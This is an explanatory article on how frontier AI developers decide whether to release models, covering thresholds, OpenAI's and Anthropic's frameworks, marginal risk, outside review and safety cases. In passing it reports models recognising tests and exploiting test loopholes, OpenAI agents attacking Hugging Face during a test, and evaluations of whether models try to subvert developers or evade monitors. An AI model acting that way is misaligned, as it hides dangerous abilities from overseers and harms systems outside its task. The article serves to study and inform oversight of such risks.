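# Written decision procedures for approving the release of advanced AI models

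## What does a written release procedure decide?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when its developer builds it. These models write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer, and some of these abilities would also help someone break into a network or make a pathogen. So somebody has to judge that the model is safe enough before the developer gives anyone access. A release procedure is the set of written steps the developer must complete before then, ending with a decision by a named person or body. "Release" here means giving any defined group access to the model, whether that group is the developer's own staff, a few chosen customers, the public, or anyone who downloads the files.

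A written release procedure decides whether a particular version of a model may be released to particular people, by a particular route, with particular protections. It cannot establish that the model is safe in general. The same version can be approved for one group and refused for another on the same day.

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the practice in 2023, and a first developer tried it that September. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. Much of that growth followed a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when the UK government announced that sixteen companies had signed a set of voluntary commitments. The central promise, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was that each company would set thresholds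 at which severe risks become intolerable and, in the extreme, would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024. A Code of Practice on how to comply with it followed in 2025, and California passed a transparency law, Senate Bill 53, the same year. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that over a hundred experts helped to prepare, that most risk management was still voluntary and that it was too early to say what the new laws would change.

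### Kinds of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale of six levels, from most closed to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access through an application that the developer runs, access through an API (an interface by which a customer's software sends requests to the model), downloadable access, and fully open.

A model that looks fully closed from outside may already be in use inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised 2026) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that appear to have been used internally before their public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects the most advanced future systems to be used internally first too, and finds hardly any governance of that use. Internal copies can also have different settings and more privileged access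 than the public version. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), governments cannot reliably tell which systems a company runs internally or whether it follows its own safety rules when using them. A procedure that starts with the public launch therefore misses the earlier internal release, which may be important.

The developer usually gives a small group of selected customers access next, while keeping the model on its own computers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that the developer can then update or shut down every copy if a problem turns up, and that a flaw does less harm when fewer people use the model. The developer keeps most of this control when it opens hosted access to the public, because it can still filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model.

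A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. The weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can't repair those copies either. Other people can also remove the model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, review experiments in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training, and others in which ten unrelated examples broke methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Few people have the money and skill to retrain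 the very largest models, but a single team that does could remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else.

A cautious developer therefore releases the weights last. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners tried the Chinese model GLM-5.3 first, wider access and an API followed, and the developer released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Several of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, the company behind the model, so the account shows how the developer meant the stages to work but is weaker evidence of how strict they were.

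### The steps in order

International risk management standards follow a common sequence of steps, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies to frontier AI. An organisation sets its scope and criteria, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad it would be, compares the estimate with the criteria, and reduces the risk if it doesn't meet them. The following sequence for a model release is a rough composite, and developers divide and name the documents in different ways.

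| Step | Document | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the release: version, users, tools, kind of access | Scope statement | Product and engineering staff |
| 2. Set the criteria | Safety framework with thresholds | Safety and policy staff |
| 3. Test the model | Capability report | Evaluation team, sometimes with outside testers |
| 4. Choose safeguards and test them | Safeguards report | Safety and security engineers |
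| 5. Write the argument for safety | Safety case or risk report | Safety team |
| 6. Review | Written comments or a recommendation | Internal committee, other teams, outside experts |
| 7. Decide | Sign-off or refusal | Named executive or committee |
| 8. Record and publish | System card, with a fuller internal file | Safety and policy staff |
| 9. Monitor | Incident reports, updated safety case | Operations and safety staff |

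The criteria in step 2 are mostly capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, described in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. To write one, staff first work out a threat model, a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe, and then ask which ability would make it possible. A typical answer is the ability to significantly help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

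Testers try to measure the most a model can do. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it, so testers suppress the refusals, give the model tools and sometimes retrain it on the task being tested. The result is still a lower bound, because someone may later discover a better technique. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

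A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as filters, access limits, monitoring, or security against theft of the weights. The risk that remains is the residual risk, which the decision-maker accepts or refuses. If it is too high, the process repeats from step 4 until the risk is acceptable or the developer drops the release. Step 5 combines the tests and safeguards into an argument about this particular release. The fullest form of that argument is a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

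Sign-off is a recorded approval in which a named person or body accepts responsibility for the decision. An override is a decision to proceed despite an unmet criterion or against the reviewers' advice, and it should be recorded as one. Outsiders have little means of checking either before the release. Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating a developer's acceptance of risk by that point.

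Monitoring can restart the whole procedure. Tse and colleagues want developers to test a model again after any material change, including changes to the tools it can use or how people access it, so approval for hosted access does not cover publishing the weights.

### Rules, judgement and the power to block

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use their thresholds in two ways. Some do not release a model that exceeds a threshold. Others set a series of levels, each requiring stronger safeguards and more senior review, and people decide case by case whether these are enough. The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework takes the second approach. According to a summary by Bengio and colleagues, engineering teams document the results for models with low risk scores, the head of a business unit must approve models at the fourth level, and an independent committee must approve those at the fifth.

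With a fixed rule, everyone knows the criteria beforehand, outsiders can check whether the company followed them, and persuasive arguments can't change whether a model meets a numerical threshold. But the rule is only as reliable as the measurement it uses, and a model that behaves differently under test can pass. Structured judgement, in which people weigh the evidence under set headings and write down their reasons, can take account of strange results that no rule covers, but it leaves more room for persuasion.

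In practice the two are hard to separate, because most of the published rules apply to the risk that remains after safeguards. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the rule at the "high" risk level is "do not release", but release becomes possible once the risk is brought down to "moderate", and somebody has to judge whether the safeguards have done that. The Seoul promise has the same structure. Explicit quantitative limits on risk would leave less room for argument, but Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers, unlike the aviation and nuclear power industries, typically set none. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers mostly judge risks one at a time, and that it remains unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should block a release that seems acceptable on every other count.

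The powers of the reviewers matter as much as the form of the criteria. Some reviewers only give advice, which the decision-maker may set aside, while others have to agree before the release goes ahead. Under Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025, internal teams' comments were advice to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. NVIDIA's committee at the fifth level can, on paper, block a release. Overriding an adviser takes one signature, but to get past a reviewer who can block, management has to change the rule, replace the reviewer or break the procedure, all of which are harder to do quietly.

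### Two ways to be wrong

The decision-maker can err by releasing a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. Releasing a dangerous model mostly harms other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack or a disease. Holding back a safe model forgoes revenue and also deprives the public of benefits. Tse and colleagues list people who lose out when weights are not released openly, including security teams who would have used the model to find flaws in their own systems, researchers who need the weights to study how models work, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. Governments face a related problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

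A release decision involves two possible errors, releasing a dangerous model and withholding a safe one. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the harm from the first error, and B the harm from the second. The expected harm is p × L for releasing and (1 − p) × B for withholding, so releasing does less expected harm only when p is smaller than B / (B + L). If L is 99 times B, the developer should release only when p is below 1 per cent. There are no agreed figures for B and L, so the formula cannot settle an actual case, but it does explain how two people can accept the same test results and still disagree, because one is thinking mostly about B and the other about L. L also depends on how the model is released. Hosted access lowers it because the developer can withdraw the model, while publishing the weights raises it. A developer can end a delay whenever the evidence improves,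 but cannot recover the benefits lost in the meantime.

The choice of criterion can determine whether a model is released before anyone argues about the model itself. Suppose a model solves 12 of 20 problems in a computer hacking test (the numbers are invented).

- A developer that plans hosted access with monitoring has set its limit at 15. It releases the model.
- A developer that plans to publish the weights has set its limit at 10, since it will have no way to monitor anyone. It holds the model back. Tse and colleagues argue for exactly this kind of difference: the same ability should count as crossing a threshold sooner when the weights are public.
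- Another developer also plans to publish the weights but looks only at marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and tools already pose. Free models already solve 13 of the problems, so it publishes.

All three criteria have serious defenders. A known weakness of the marginal criterion is that many small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

### Why the order might matter

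If a company picks its criterion after the score of 12 has come in, whoever picks it also decides the outcome, and many people will want to influence that choice.

An advocate is anyone who argues for releasing or delaying the model. Frontier releases attract strong advocates. Commercial staff have customers waiting and worry about a competitor's launch. Researchers may want the model released so that others can study it and build on it. Safety staff may want another month of tests, and they too have reasons to prefer one criterion over another. Even if everyone is honest, the decision can be skewed, because each advocate can find a respectable standard that the model happens to pass or fail, and the most persuasive or most senior advocate may prevail.

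Forced sequencing is a rule that certain steps must be finished before others may begin. Typically, the company sets its criteria before it sees any results, and reviewers write down their own judgements before open debate starts. Advocates can still argue their case, but they can't choose the criteria after seeing the results or shape everyone's first impression. Readers of the file can also see later who changed their mind and when.

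A rigid order can prevent learning. It would have prevented some in a fictional case that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, about a robotics company's decision to use an AI coding agent. They found that the decision, the system and the argument for its safety kept changing one another, and that altering one sometimes resolved a difficulty in understanding another. One solution is to allow late changes to the criteria but treat each as an override that needs a date, a reason and a signature.

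Barrett and colleagues also warn that pressure to move fast reduces scrutiny, and that AI tools can now produce coherent-looking documents that no human understands. A company could use such documents to complete all nine steps in the right order, and the person signing at step 7 might not know what they had approved.

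## How do AI developers decide whether to release a model?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives make the final decision to release a frontier model, and the staff who test and review it advise them. The two procedures are similar partly because developers borrow from each other. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes in footnotes that its two main reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria. The procedures became less alike in 2026. Anthropic stopped tying its main safety report to individual releases and dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI wrote a second framework to satisfy regulators and then began rewriting the first.

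### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI tests for three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Its concern is severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" when it opens an unprecedented route, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new pathogen. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, even if nobody plans to release it.

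OpenAI starts a review when a planned release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold and no existing report covers the risk. This includes every frontier model meant for outside users, as well as AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. A model that has already been reviewed may need another review if OpenAI publishes its weights or lets customers retrain it. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies.

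OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. For each test, the company sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the model scores below those levels, the group may conclude that it has reached neither the High nor the Critical threshold and recommend nothing further. The group can also find that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might include a laboratory study, attempts by experts to misuse the model, or tests by an outside organisation.

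OpenAI also wants "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the scores alone don't settle the matter. Suppose a model scores above the threshold in a hacking test, and an engineer then discovers that half the problems were in its training data. The group can discount the score, which would still count under a fixed rule. This freedom also helps advocates of release, who can start looking for faults in the test once they know the score.

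If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI does not define this standard with a number.

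The Safety Advisory Group sends every recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject it. The group therefore cannot stop a release by itself, unlike the committee that must approve the riskiest models at NVIDIA. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. Overriding the group can still be awkward, because OpenAI promises to record the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact them.

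When the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

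The rule for Critical models is much stricter on paper. OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. In August 2026, the company said that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model until stricter security was in place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 18 August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had little choice but to write new rules, since the old ones specified no safeguards for the level Astra might reach. But it was now choosing the criteria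 with a particular model in view, which setting criteria in advance is supposed to prevent.

### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's transparency law and the EU's Code of Practice. When announcing it, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

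The two documents define severe harm differently. The governance framework includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would meet that threshold but not the one in the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI has not yet set levels for manipulation and argues that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

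There are three risk tiers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. In the cyber category, a Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public resources, or assists attacks that use known methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The top two tiers closely follow the wording of High and Critical.

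The Preparedness Framework, however, sets out what OpenAI should do at each threshold through a general rule, and its tier tables contain only descriptions and examples. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures bring the risk down. The company decides what is acceptable by reviewing the tiers, adding "appropriate safety margins" and again using holistic judgement. It says that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is cautious, but OpenAI describes it as past practice and does not promise to repeat it.

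If the company accepts the risk, it has to write down why, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. This is one of the more useful requirements in either document, because it gives staff a reason to reopen the decision without having to win an argument about whether circumstances have really changed. In a hypothetical case, the justification for a hosted model might depend on a filter that stops nearly all requests for help with weapons. The company should then write that the justification fails if someone publishes a reliable way around the filter. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its report to regulators as appropriate when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for example by further training that changes what the model can do, new connections to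 other systems, or a serious incident.

Outside advice is mostly optional. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which could mean independent tests or an opinion for the Safety Advisory Group. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group "may opt" to consult independent experts, and OpenAI will work with outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI could therefore follow both documents and still release a model that no outsider had examined, although it says it will run the automated tests and produce the reports and the written justification.

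### Training, internal use and the outside assessors

Both documents apply mainly to models that are about to reach users, but a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the hosting site Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. On 29 September OpenAI published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for success. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

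Some of OpenAI's recommendations resemble a release procedure. It says developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They should also store transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can later alter them, and run a live monitor that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a run before it does harm. OpenAI was more tentative about documentation. According to The Indian Express, it treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

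In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from other systems. For internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

The same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations can see some of the material that OpenAI's own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in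 the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

Apollo's terms are known in more detail. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
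- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subverting its developers, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The restriction on interviews could matter more than these cuts. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

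thezvi thinks the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September, which was to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, which is an easier standard to meet. A published report also carries no vote on a release. Its effect depends on what executives, regulators and customers do after they read it.

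### Anthropic's rules in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, came closer to setting a requirement for release. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels and required all the company's models at the time to meet the second level, ASL-2. A model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon needed ASL-3, which had stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

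Anthropic required full testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through it. A model met this standard if it had improved as much as the company would expect from at least four times as much training computation, or if six months of improvements in technique had accumulated. Otherwise no further testing was necessary, although a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could still order it.

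Anthropic put the burden of proof on staff who wanted to keep the weaker protections. They had to show that they had identified the important threats, that tests gave strong evidence the model lacked the dangerous skills, and that a realistic attacker could not draw those skills out of it. They also had to forecast how much better the model might do before the next round of tests. If they couldn't make this case, Anthropic would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

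Staff then wrote a Capability Report and, where the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether each report was adequate. They also decided any questions about deployment. Before moving forward, they had to share their decision, the reports and the feedback on them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Release did not require approval from either body.

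If a model lacked the required safeguards, the two executives could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, Anthropic committed to withdrawing the model and replacing it with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, deleting the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need these restrictions rarely, because interim measures would usually be available. The same executives judged whether those measures were good enough, so missing safeguards did not automatically trigger the restrictions.

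Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, staff used evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced these evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) reproduces the findings of a review of how well the company complied with the stricter rules in their first year. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month limit. Testers had replaced the specified tasks for measuring autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, which is more worrying than a short delay because it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Assessing its own conduct,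 Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. It could identify the lapses only because the rules were specific, and failure to meet a vaguer requirement, such as making "a strong argument", would be much harder to detect.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. In the version in force from July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), the main document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all publicly available models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered. Staff describe the threats, the evidence about each model, the protections and the remaining risk. They then explain whether they think the benefits to the world justify that risk, which the old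 reports did not have to do.

Anthropic can release a model without writing a new Risk Report. If a public model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed, it publishes an analysis of that model when it deploys it. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant deployment decisions. But under the old policy, executives had to accept a case about a particular model before its release, while a Risk Report describes the company's position on a given date. A periodic report probably gives a better picture of several models in use together, and it reduces the deadline pressure on its writers, but it does less to hold back any single launch.

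Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer now receive internal comments on the Risk Report before they approve it, which improves on the earlier order of review. Subject experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. In 2025, Anthropic generally collected comments to improve its future methods, and said only that it would "likely" seek them before a high-stakes decision. The board and the trust, however, now learn of the decision promptly after approval. Anthropic sets no rule for a disagreement between the two executives. If both must agree, the officer can block a release, provided the officer is willing to refuse the chief executive.

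Employees are another check. Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have ordinary clearance. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach at least one member of the board. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedure, but the review does not assess whether its decisions were right.

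### Marginal risk

If the risk from the whole industry is high and the argument that the marginal risk is small plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also compare its abilities and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its judgement, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

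An invented example helps show why this argument deserves extra scrutiny. Suppose other companies' models create a 20 per cent chance of some catastrophe, and a new model would create a 5 per cent chance if it were the only one in the world. If the two risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe with all the models in use is 1 − (0.80 × 0.95), or 24 per cent. The new model's marginal risk is therefore 4 percentage points, only slightly less than its absolute risk of 5 per cent.

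Judging each model by its marginal risk becomes a bigger problem when the risks overlap. If six companies' models would all give the same help to the same group of terrorists, withdrawing one would change nothing because the terrorists would use another, but withdrawing all six would remove the danger. Each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the six together are responsible for the whole risk.

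Anthropic addresses part of this problem by promising to state the absolute risk as well, even where its own contribution is small. Requiring approval from the board and the trust also makes the argument harder to use, but this requirement applies only if someone first decides that marginal risk played a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about interpreting the policy, so that decision may well fall to one of the two people whose power the requirement limits. OpenAI's version of the rule has no comparable board vote in its main text, but it does require the company to stay more protective than the rival it points to.

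### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable, whatever other developers did. Such conditions were common at the time. The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which developers would stop developing and deploying models if their protections were insufficient.

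Anthropic now describes this as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI development proceeds. The company that stopped would also lose influence on policy and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

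The policy therefore lists two sets of measures for each dangerous ability: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, the company plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detection. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. Developers should be able to argue that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to bypass the safeguards or steal the weights. Because the two sets appear side by side, readers can see how far Anthropic's firm commitment falls short of what it believes safety requires.

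It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that can automate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. It will then delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

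Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. A promise would arguably be most valuable then, though it would also be hardest to keep. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to know whether the conditions for either promise are met. In April 2026, according to its log, the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification creates no new obligation.

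A good reply to Anthropic's argument is that every developer can make the same case by pointing to the others, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. A promise that does not depend on what competitors do gives other developers some reason to think that restraint is possible. It also puts pressure on the company's own staff long before any pause, because they know that a late safeguard will delay a product. Anthropic regards this pressure as a past success of the policy. It hopes to preserve it with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which it grades its progress, but it says the goals are not hard commitments.

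In Anthropic's defence, a promise that a company would break under pressure may be worse than an honest statement of what it will do, because other people plan around the promise. How much the change matters depends largely on whether Anthropic would have stopped while its competitors went ahead. That situation never arose under the old policy, so there is no direct evidence either way. Since the change, Anthropic no longer has to break or openly rewrite a published rule to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

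### When outside review becomes compulsory

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the published version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The trust can also request a review at any time, and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic bars anyone with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff from serving as a reviewer. Reviewers see nearly all of the report, and the company will ask them to publish their disagreements.

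Outside reviewers may publish too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The board does not have to wait for their comments. The company says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review first and may require this later. That order would be better, since directors who have already approved a report have a reason to defend it.

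Much therefore depends on the definition of "highly capable", which has been hard to write. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it plausibly doubles the overall rate of progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at the doubled rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

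In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when it would be dramatically slower without AI. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. But if human researchers were running out of easy discoveries while AI did more and more of the work, the overall rate might hardly change. This test would then not trigger an outside review, even though the company had come to depend heavily on its own models.

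### Who can rewrite the rules

Set side by side, the procedures differ most in what happens when safeguards are inadequate.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A release that could plausibly reach a threshold and that no existing report covers | A notably more capable model, or six months of improvements | The calendar, or a significantly more capable or riskier model |
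| Main documents | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Capability Report and Safeguards Report | Risk Report, with analyses of single models in between |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, sometimes outside experts | Internal and outside experts | Internal staff, usually outside experts |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
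| Usual part of the board | A committee oversees decisions | Learns of the decision before the company moves forward | Learns of the decision after approval |
| If safeguards are inadequate | No release of a High model; no further development of a Critical one | Restrict release and further training | Explain the risks and benefits; promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |

Executives who can't meet a rule may be able to change it, so the procedure for amendments also matters. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the company's governance framework. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary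 "for oversight", and the company publishes them with its reasons within 30 days of the update. OpenAI could therefore apply an amended rule to a release before anyone outside the company had seen the amendment.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, tightening some rules and loosening others. In April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the number of employees entitled to the full Risk Report, citing sensitive information and the company's growth, and committed to disclosing every redaction in the public version. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes with its reasons, which lets readers tell whether it changed a rule to improve it or because the rule had become inconvenient. That would be hard to tell from comparing the versions alone.

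## How does a safety case argue that a model is safe enough?

Whatever rules a developer adopts, somebody has to show that a particular model meets them. Whoever writes a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and has to give reasons, backed by evidence, for believing otherwise. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and engineers have since applied it to aircraft, railways, oil platforms and self-driving cars.

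After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow a list of design rules without ever assessing whether its whole system was safe. Safety cases spread in response. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern about AI. A developer might follow its own safety framework exactly, but the framework's thresholds might be in the wrong place. They therefore want a safety case to show that the company followed its framework and to explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

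### The parts of the argument

The top-level claim of a safety case, like the release decision it supports, covers only a particular version of a system, group of users and set of safeguards, and it should specify how long it holds. The case also needs a standard for "safe enough". In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least one in ten million.

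A safety case divides its top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, and keeps dividing them until evidence can support each one directly. The evidence might be test results, security audits, expert opinions or forecasts. Each level also needs an inference, which is the reason for thinking that the lower claims together establish the one above. This inference is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI safety cases because it put evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, so a reader would have to guess why the evidence ruled such attacks out.

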